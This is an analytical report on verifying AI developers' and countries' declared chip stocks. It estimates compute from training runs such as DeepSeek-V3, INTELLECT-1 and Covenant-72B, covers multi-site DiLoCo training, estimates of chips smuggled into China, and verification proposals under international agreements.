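The synthetic data line is based on two FLOP per active parameter for each token generated, so a trillion tokens take 7.4 × 10²² FLOP. Generating text, like reinforcement learning, uses chips inefficiently, so the range is based on utilization of 10% at one end and 3% at the other. A developer that discards most of the generated text needs several times as much compute.

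A company that rents chips pays for them even while they sit idle, so the R&D total already includes idle research time, and a separate line would count it twice. Serving chips are different because demand rises and falls during the day. On average, 410 of the chips DeepSeek needed at its peak were free for other work, which comes to 3.6 million chip-hours a year. That is more than V3 took, but a pretraining run needs the same chips day and night for weeks, so the spare hours are better suited to experiments and synthetic data.

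The division between these lines is shifting as AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates compute and includes a snapshot. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven R&D took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A budget based on 2024 or 2025 could therefore miss a substantial workload.

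### When 2,048 chips stop being enough

Zhao and colleagues trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. A company that declared those chips as its entire fleet would have 2,048 × 8,760, or 17.9 million, chip-hours a year. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or 15.5% of that. This share is between Z.ai's 12.3% and MiniMax's 22.6%, so the fleet seems about the right size for a company that only does research. Adding R1's reinforcement learning raises the share only to 16.4%.

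The fit is weaker than it looks, because correcting MiniMax's share for both the missing quarter and DeepSeek's higher utilization would lower it to about 11%. V3's 15.5% would then exceed the share at all three companies, and 2,048 chips would look rather few even for research.

Serving users changes the result much more. The number of chips a company probably needs is

chips = (final-run chip-hours ÷ final-run share of R&D + serving chip-hours) ÷ 8,760

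The next table uses the published shares of 9.6% to 22.6% and varies the serving load. The percentages are fractions of R&D and inference compute combined.

| Serving load | Chips probably needed | A declared fleet of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,400–3,300 | Within the range |
| 5%, as at Z.ai | 1,500–3,500 | Within the range |
| 21%, as at MiniMax | 1,800–4,200 | Near the bottom |
| 40%, as at Anthropic in 2025 | 2,300–5,500 | Too small |
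| DeepSeek's load in February 2025 | 3,200–5,500 | Much too small |

With DeepSeek's load, an average of 1,814 of the 2,048 chips would be serving users. The other 234 could supply about 2 million chip-hours a year, so training V3 would take them 16 months, even if they ran no experiments. At the daytime peak, serving users alone would take 176 more chips than the fleet has.

This is consistent with DeepSeek's account of V3. The company finished the model before the end of 2024, and R1 brought in many of its users only afterwards. It could have used all 2,048 chips for training during the two-month run, then used them to serve users. DeepSeek also never declared 2,048 chips as its whole stock. The calculation would be evidence against such a declaration if the company also kept training new models while serving that many people.

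The calculation also assumes that the fleet stays the same size all year, which is often wrong. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts that spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a fleet grew steadily at the same fourfold annual rate and reached 2,048 chips in December, it would have supplied only about 9.7 million chip-hours during the year. Training V3 would have used 29% of that, more than the final-run share at any of the three companies. A verifier who multiplies the declared year-end chip count by 8,760 hours can therefore miss a real shortage.

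### Why a budget is weaker evidence than the run itself

A fleet budget raises the number of chips a company probably needs, which makes a small declaration look more suspicious. But most of the increase is based on how other companies work. A developer needs about 900 H800s for 54 days to train V3, even at the best documented efficiency, but it doesn't have to use three to nine times as much compute on other research.

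A company behind the leaders can spend less by reading their papers, training on their models' answers and skipping ideas that have already failed. Denain and Wu suggest this as a possible reason for MiniMax's high share, and cite Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern. The savings also seem to have limits. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

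Serving is easier to move elsewhere. A developer can publish the weights and let other companies run the model, limit how much each customer uses, or serve users on slower chips that would be poor for training. It can also rent the serving chips abroad. If it does none of this and serves a known number of users from its own data centres, it must have the chips to do so, and its own traffic figures are much better evidence than another company's spending ratio. DeepSeek's peak of 2,224 chips is evidence of this better kind because it is based on the company's own count.

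Suppose a developer of a V3-like model has as many users as DeepSeek and declares 1,500 chips. The declaration passes the test for the training run, which needed about 900 chips at best, but falls well short of the 3,200 to 5,500 in the budget. It would be reasonable to ask who serves the users and where the experiments ran, but premature to accuse the developer of hiding chips, because a single contract with a cloud company could answer both questions. A declaration of 500 chips would be much harder to explain if the run had to fit into 54 days, because 500 would be too few even if the developer used them for nothing else.

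Records of what the chips were used for could replace some of the guesswork. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every workload with its chip-hours, chip type, user and model, so that auditors can check how a company divides its compute. They designed the log to verify a slowdown in AI research, but it would also show how much of a declared fleet was free for a particular run. They concede that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, and estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

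If that error applied to all of a fleet's chip time, it would matter more for a larger fleet. For 2,048 chips, 6% of a year is 1.1 million chip-hours, less than half of what V3 took. For OpenAI's estimated fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, it is about 890 million chip-hours, enough for about 320 runs the size of V3.

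## INTELLECT-1 and training spread over several sites

A training run can use chips at several sites. In late 2024 Prime Intellect trained a language model, INTELLECT-1, on servers in up to eight data centres on three continents, linked over the internet. The largest AI companies also spread runs over several of their own data centres. A verifier who looks for the required chips at one site may not find them, even if every site has declared its chips correctly.

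### Why training usually needs fast links

In ordinary training, groups of chips average their gradients, or corrections to the model's weights, after every step, which requires very fast connections. Servers in a data centre can exchange up to 3.2 trillion bits a second, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). The connections between the servers that trained INTELLECT-1 carried between 500 million and 4 billion bits a second.

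Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long ordinary training of DeepSeek-V3 would take over home connections that upload 60 million bits a second. Exchanging 671 billion gradients at 32 bits each would take about eight days at each step. Training took about 235,000 steps, so the run would last 5,000 years.

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

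Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method that lets sites work alone for long periods. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. Each round has four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights to find how much they changed.
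4. The sites average these changes and use the result to update the starting weights, which gives them the shared copy for the next round.

The last step also uses momentum, which carries over part of the earlier rounds' changes so that movements in a consistent direction build up.

The sites communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, which cuts traffic by a factor of H. Douillard and colleagues used 500 steps in their main experiment, with eight groups of chips and a model of 150 million parameters. The resulting model predicted text slightly better than one trained in the ordinary way with the same data and compute. But the copies drift apart between rounds, and averaging them too rarely makes the predictions somewhat worse. With 1,000 steps between rounds, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 2.9% higher than with 50.

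### INTELLECT-1 in one country and across continents

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule. The run lasted 42 days and used up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100s, from 30 contributors. The servers trained separately for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, then exchanged their changes to the model in 8 bits instead of 32. Together, these measures cut traffic between servers by a factor of 400.

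Jaghouar and colleagues measured utilization with the servers in different places. The last column is the extra chip time compared with no communication.

| Location of the servers | Typical time to average the changes | Share of time spent computing | Utilization | Extra chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | – | 100% | 43.3% | – |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% | 5% |
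| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% | 17% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% | 20% |

At 36–41% utilization, training INTELLECT-1 needed 41,000 to 47,000 chip-hours. The peak of 112 chips, running for all 42 days, would have supplied 113,000. The main reason for the gap is probably that the run started with only four servers and added others gradually. Training also stopped for 30 to 60 minutes whenever a new server joined, and the team once had to return to a checkpoint after losing four of its 12 servers at once. A verifier who multiplied the peak number of chips by the length of the run would get more than twice the chip time the model needed.

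### Larger runs over the internet

The largest documented run of this kind is Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is eight times the compute used for INTELLECT-1, but about 4% of the 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP estimated for Kimi K3. Anyone with at least eight B200s could join, and at least 70 participants contributed during the run.

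Covenant's participants averaged their changes every 30 steps. To compress them, they sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced the data by a factor of 146 compared with sending every number in 32 bits. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing.

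Lidin and colleagues call that figure "compute utilization", but it should not go into the chip formula, because chips can compute at far below their peak speed. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, which on eight B200s works out at 22% of the 16-bit peak, including communication time. SK Telecom's figure for A.X K2, trained on the same type of chip in a single cluster, was 23%.

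Covenant lost more chip time by rejecting work. Because anyone could join, software checked the participants' changes and used only the best. On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes at each step, and the software accepted changes from 16.9 of them. If every participant had the same number of chips, the run occupied 44% more chips than the accepted work required.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several sites, because most of the chips only generate answers and can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports training a 32-billion-parameter model this way on a global network open to anyone. According to Epoch AI, generating the answers took four times as much compute as training the model on them.

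Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models. Compute for the internet runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because small companies and volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. The volunteer computing project Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a rate that would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is more than the middle estimate for Kimi K3, so a network of volunteers could in principle train a model of that size, though not one at the frontier.

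### The cost of adding more sites

Besides needing time for communication, a model trained with DiLoCo can also learn less from each operation. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained with one to eight copies learning in parallel against ordinary training on the same number of tokens. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss (prediction error) was 0.1% lower than with ordinary training for two copies, 0.3% higher for four and 1.1% higher for eight. At 35 million parameters, the loss with eight copies was 3.9% higher, so the gap shrinks as models grow.

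A verifier needs to know the penalty in compute. Charles and colleagues fitted a curve for ordinary training in which loss is proportional to the number of parameters to the power of −0.0953. They used 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the model's size, and loss is proportional to compute to the power of about −0.048. A 1.1% higher loss is therefore equivalent to training with about a fifth less compute, and the developer would need about 25% more compute to make up for it.

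Epoch AI gives a higher figure of 50% for going from one copy to eight, partly because DiLoCo with a single copy does slightly better than ordinary training, so Epoch AI's comparison starts from a better model. Epoch AI also extends the trend to 10,000 copies and gets six times as much compute as centralized training, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

The penalty may not disappear for very large models. The curves fitted by Charles and colleagues imply that training with four copies should match ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters. But when they trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, the loss with four copies was still 0.18% and 0.29% higher. The gap at 10 billion parameters is equivalent to about 6% more compute. Covenant-72B is larger, but there is no matching model trained the ordinary way to compare it with. It scored higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B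 on MMLU, a knowledge test (67.1% against 65.6%), and lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). Llama 2 was trained on different data, and nearly twice as much of it.

A verifier should not add this penalty to a 6ND estimate based on the actual number of tokens, because D already includes any extra tokens the developer used to make up for the lower quality. The penalty matters when a verifier guesses the compute from a model's capability, because that guess will be too low for a DiLoCo model.

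### Several data centres under one owner

Large companies can avoid the DiLoCo penalty by laying dedicated fibre between their sites and averaging gradients at every step as usual. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* quotes Google's report that it trained Gemini Ultra this way across multiple data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* adds that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 km apart.

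Developers spread training over several sites mainly because few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity to one customer. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are therefore working on networks that join data centres in different regions.

Epoch AI worked through a much larger case, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on 10 gigawatts of chips at 23 sites, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. The run processes 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which takes about 1.8 million steps. Each step can take just under five seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days. Epoch AI allowed a quarter of a second of that for averaging the gradients. A signal needs 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the data takes most of the rest of the quarter second.

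The run would take at most 5% longer across several sites than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses when they can get enough power, because a spread-out run is harder to engineer and has more links that can fail.

### Adding up declared sites

Spreading a run out doesn't change the number of operations that 6ND counts. It increases the chip time by the share lost to communication:

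chip-hours across sites = chip-hours at one site ÷ share of time spent computing

Suppose a developer trains a model like Kimi K3 in 75 days and says it used four sites. The middle estimate for a single site was 4.0 million chip-hours, or about 2,200 GB200s. If the four sites lose as much time as INTELLECT-1 did across three continents, the total rises to 4.0 ÷ 0.83 = 4.8 million chip-hours, or about 2,700 chips.

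| Site | Owner | Declared GB200s | Days in the run | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer | 900 | 75 | 1.62 million |
| B | Developer | 600 | 75 | 1.08 million |
| C | Cloud company | 800 | 75 | 1.44 million |
| D | Another cloud company | 500 | 30 | 0.36 million |
| Total | | 2,800 | | 4.50 million |

No site has more than a third of the 2,700 chips needed. If the verifier counted only the two sites that the developer owns, 1,200 chips would seem to be missing. Adding the rented sites, with each site counted once, brings the total to 2,800, which would be enough if every site took part for the whole run. Site D took part for only 30 days, so the four sites supplied 6% fewer chip-hours than the estimate requires. This shortfall is not evidence of undeclared chips, because the estimate for K3 could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.5.

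The verifier has to add chip-hours across sites because sites can join and leave during a run. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested a version of DiLoCo in which no site waits for the others. In one simulation, they quadrupled the number of sites for part of a run, which cut the training time by 38% without changing the total number of operations. They also combined two generations of Google's chips in one run. When a run mixes chips in this way, the verifier has to convert each site's chip-hours to a common unit before adding them.

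As with utilization, a verifier who wants to show that the combined stock is too small should use the estimate of communication loss most favourable to the developer. A company with good fibre might lose less than 5% of its training time to communication.

### Whether a stock comparison still works

Large single sites have been useful to governments because they are "easily detectable and concentrated in the hands of a few entities", as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) puts it. Training over many sites removes both advantages. The chips may have dozens of owners in several countries, and a verifier who can see only one country's declarations can't calculate the total. For Covenant-72B, even the organizers could not supply a full list of owners. They counted participants by their blockchain identifiers, which can change hands, so their count of 70 is a minimum. Epoch AI concludes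 that such projects limit which models governments can regulate, if enforcement depends on training happening in large data centres.

On the other hand, a run spread over several sites needs slightly more chips, and a complete count of a company's or country's chips would include them wherever they were. The runs with many unknown owners are also small so far. Covenant-72B had an average of about 135 B200s contributing at a time, if each participant had eight. Leading developers' multi-site runs use far more chips, but at a few very large sites under one owner. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's example would each draw at least 300 megawatts. Such an owner can list its sites and show which ones took part.

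Multi-site training therefore defeats a check that compares the compute a model needed with the chips in one building, but it only complicates a comparison with all the chips a developer owned or rented. That comparison would also fail if strangers could pool enough chips to train a model like Kimi K3, because no single developer's declaration would cover all the chips used. The verifier would have to compare the model's compute with the combined chips of every country involved, and that total would rarely be too small for one training run.

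## China's whole chip stock and the gaps in its records

Comparing a model with a whole country's chips requires a figure for the country's stock. China has bought chips legally, made its own and smuggled others in, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Nobody has published a full count, so the total is an estimate too. The number of smuggled chips alone is about as uncertain as the number that trained Kimi K3.

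### Smuggled chips, estimated from both ends

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from each end.

The diversion estimate starts with chips that allegedly went missing outside China. Epoch AI collected cases from indictments and press reports, covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of that computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other involves the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and 50,000 chips (111,000 H100-equivalents) that Nvidia could not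 find.

Some allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of the Megaspeed chips, then takes about 20% off the total. The last step allows for smuggling that nobody noticed:

smuggled chips ≈ alleged chips that probably arrived ÷ detection rate

If we take the middle value for each case, about 153,000 H100-equivalents probably arrived. Dividing that by Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000, not far from the 530,000 from its simulation for this route.

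The detection rate is largely a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on the detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which it puts at 25% and 33%. Its main text gives a range of 10–80%, but a note gives 10–60%. With the other inputs at their middle values, a rate of 10% would mean 1.5 million smuggled H100-equivalents, 60% would mean 255,000 and 80% would mean 190,000. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the smuggling estimate, but uncertainty about the detection rate could account for most of the estimate's range.

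Thailand's limited data-centre capacity gives the Supermicro allegation some support. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites reports that a Bangkok company received at least about $2.5 billion of the servers. They would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. It seems unlikely that one little-known company could have run them there.

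For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, 20 to 200 in 2025, and in most periods 204 to 12,000 chips per seller a year. The geometric midpoints of the 2024 ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. A few very large sellers would raise that total, and so would buyers who arrange their own imports. Epoch AI assumed that these buyers account for about 18% of smuggled chips. This method gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

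Epoch AI then averaged the estimates from the two routes, giving more weight to diversion because the indictments contain specific quantities. Averaging narrowed the range and raised its lower limit to 290,000, above the lower limits for both diversion (180,000) and resale (230,000). This is reasonable only if the errors in the two estimates are mostly independent. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the same chips probably appear in both, so the true range is likely somewhat wider.

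### Earlier estimates

Two earlier estimates are lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, adds an estimate for 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

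| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100, although CNAS assumed that about a third were older, slower A100s. Correcting this would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000. Epoch AI's figure is higher mainly because Epoch assumes more smuggled chips in both years and a larger share of Blackwells in 2025.

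The three estimates have overlapping ranges, but they don't confirm one another as well as independent measurements would, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI adapted its resale method from CNAS's. The estimates also depend on a handful of large cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 until the Supermicro case became public, which raised it by 30%.

Records inside China show that some restricted chips arrived. Selling them is legal there, so buyers have less reason to hide the purchase. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Grunewald notes that Chinese financing documents describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner is reportedly a drone distributor, and the seller was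 part of an online alcohol business. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are correct, Moonshot had chips in China that would not appear in its purchases or in any licensed stock.

### Legal, domestic and rented chips

ChinaTalk also estimated the rest of the chips available to Chinese companies.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
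| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Measured in H100-equivalents, almost half of these imports are H20s. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, but they are slow chips and add up to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend chips account for more than three-quarters of the domestic total, but ChinaTalk warns that nobody outside China has properly tested how close they come to their advertised speed.

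The figure for remote access is the least certain of the four. It comes from a simulation that combines known clusters, such as one that ByteDance uses in the Malaysian state of Johor, with a multiplier for clusters nobody has found. ChinaTalk doubts that these chips are of much use for large training runs because of the delay in sending data to and from China. The delay would matter if a developer split one run between Beijing and Johor, but not if it trained the model entirely in Johor and downloaded the weights. The new US rule on remote access may shrink this part of the total in 2027.

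A reader of the ChinaTalk article cited an official speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2025. The reader's citation doesn't give a number format. The figure equals 1.6 million H100s at their 16-bit peak, close to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts inside China, but only 0.8 million at their 8-bit peak. The difference between the 16-bit and 8-bit counts is larger than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips, so the official figure can't show whether smuggled chips are missing from it.

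### H200s approved, stored and delivered

None of these totals includes the H200s that the US began licensing for China in 2026, which could have nearly tripled the country's legal imports. From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. A US House committee released the figures in November 2026.

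Few of these chips have reached mainland China. A Commerce Department official told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Beijing was approving deliveries one at a time and making companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. The table tracks the chips from application to delivery.

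| Stage | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Companies applied to ship | More than 3.4 million | US licence records |
| US government approved | 879,000 | US licence records |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | Two unnamed people |
| In mainland China, November 2026 | About 40,000 | Grunewald's estimate |

The figure for Hong Kong comes from a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and has since stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 per chip, the price in two of the H100 cases in Epoch AI's database, those sales would amount to about 96,000 chips, while a stockpile of 600,000 would cost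 $15 billion. Sales before July can't make up much of the difference if Nvidia had shipped very few chips by then. Nvidia may not yet have counted some of the stored chips as sold, or the two people may have been wrong.

A verifier who treated the US approvals as China's licensed stock would count about 20 times as many chips as have probably arrived. The approvals are a safe upper limit for an accusation of smuggling, because they include every chip that could have come in legally. But with a limit that high, the verifier would miss almost any shortfall. Even the actual deliveries are large compared with what one training run needs. Reuters reported that several Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s. At 35% utilization, that many could train a model of Kimi K3's size in about six weeks.

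### Megaspeed's missing chips

An investigator can sometimes find missing chips by comparing two records of the same stock, without estimating what any model needed. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips. That leaves a gap of about 50,000, more than a third of the imports.

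Chips can be missing from such a count for innocent reasons. New servers may still be in a warehouse or on a ship, and old ones may be away for repair. Megaspeed could also have resold some legally to another company in the region. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses. But Nvidia has not said how many were there, and two of the eight data-centre operators it said it had visited told Bloomberg that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia could largely settle the matter by giving investigators each chip's serial number and location.

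The answer also affects the national estimate, because the missing chips are part of Epoch AI's diversion figures. Removing them from the simple version of the sum lowers the result from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100-equivalents. However, The Information, citing two people, reported that Megaspeed's former chief executive had helped arrange shipments through Chinese companies that brought about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than all the cases in Epoch AI's database combined. If the report is true, it supports the assumption that most smuggling goes unnoticed, although some of those chips may be ones that Megaspeed imported.

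The Megaspeed case was still open in November 2026. The US Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and inspected it with Singaporean officials in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore opened a separate investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Singapore's police found too little evidence that the former chief executive had committed such offences, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

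### The gap in trade with Malaysia

The second mismatch is between Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers, at the same price per chip as in the Supermicro case, it would account for about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents.

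Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. The exporter has a reason to disguise the cargo, and CNAS cites sellers who relabelled shipments as tea or toys. The importer has less reason to lie to Chinese customs, since China does not enforce American export controls. C4ADS found shipping records for 50 diversions of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but these diversions total only $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap.

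Legal trade can create the same gap. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are sent. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sells it on to Shenzhen, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia makes many servers, so this could explain much of the gap. Import values also include freight and insurance, but these normally add only a few percent.

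Customs codes are another source of error because they do not clearly distinguish AI servers from basic laptops (TrendForce, 2025). The two countries may have put the same machines in different categories, and the categories do not show whether a server contained restricted chips. An investigator could include Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore in the comparison to see how much of the gap disappears, then check the paperwork for the largest remaining shipments. Malaysia should have better records from July 2025, when it began requiring permits to export or tranship American AI chips (TrendForce, *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains*, 2025).

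### Five training runs against a national stock

Unemployment Labs' best estimates for five of the models with Blackwell traces add up to 6,600 to 9,250 chips. That is about 16,000 to 23,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. Even if every run was at the top of its range, the five together would have needed only 10% of that median.

Even with the developers' other research included, the five models would have needed only a small fraction of the chips in the smuggling estimate. Final runs took 9.6% to 22.6% of research spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If the same shares apply here and each run took about 75 days, the research behind the five models would have used 18,000 to 42,000 H100-equivalents for a year, or 3–6% of the smuggling estimate. At 35% utilization, 660,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 580 runs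 of Kimi K3's size in a year. If China has that many smuggled chips, most of them must be serving users, doing other companies' work or sitting idle, and finished models provide little evidence about any of these.

A companion article on ChinaTalk estimated the chips needed for all of China's AI workloads, including training and serving its models. It also reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the two writers compared results only after finishing. But the article's estimate is meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. Removing every smuggled chip from its count would leave 2.4 million, still well inside the range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A calculation of what China's AI industry needs therefore can't show whether the smuggled chips exist.

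The chip count is much more useful for checking a company's declaration than a country's. If Moonshot declared that it had owned and rented only 200 GB200s, the declaration would be very hard to believe. Training K3 on 20 trillion tokens with those chips would have taken almost 300 days, even in FP4 at the best documented efficiency, and Moonshot had only about 200 days. If China declared 1.8 million H100-equivalents and left out another 100,000, the five runs would still fit into the declared stock about 80 times over, so the check would not reveal the missing chips.

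## A test for a declared stock under an international agreement

Unlike outside analysts of China's chip stock, a verifier under a treaty would have a formal declaration and some right to check it. Several groups have proposed ways to run such checks. Most of these proposals start with known chips and try to establish what the chips did, whereas the chip formula starts with a finished model and works back to the chips it needed.

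### What the verification proposals would compare

Much of this work goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In its scheme, each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would then pick chips at random from an international directory of owners and check that each fingerprint fits a transcript.

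Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. If a state had 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to examine about 770 of them a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's would take about 24,000 inspections a year, because it would have used far fewer chips. But inspectors can only sample chips in the directory. Shavit points out that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. There is also no reliable way yet to prove that a transcript is genuine.

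Sales records could help fill the directory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have national authorities collect several years of records from chip makers and distributors and compare them with the clusters that companies declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens such a directory to the accounts that states keep of their nuclear material. The weak point is resale, which the makers' records don't show.

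Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre's operator would log what its chips did, and the verifier would check the log by re-running parts of the work in a facility both sides trust. The operator would then try to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a banned training run. The method requires inspectors inside the building and, for the re-running, secure access to code and data. Scher and Thiergart think that operators could start keeping logs within a year, but that re-running is one to five years away. They also warn that recomputation makes chips perform more operations than the declared work needs, which could let a cheating operator hide other work.

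Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give a formula for the chip-hours that declared work explains:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)

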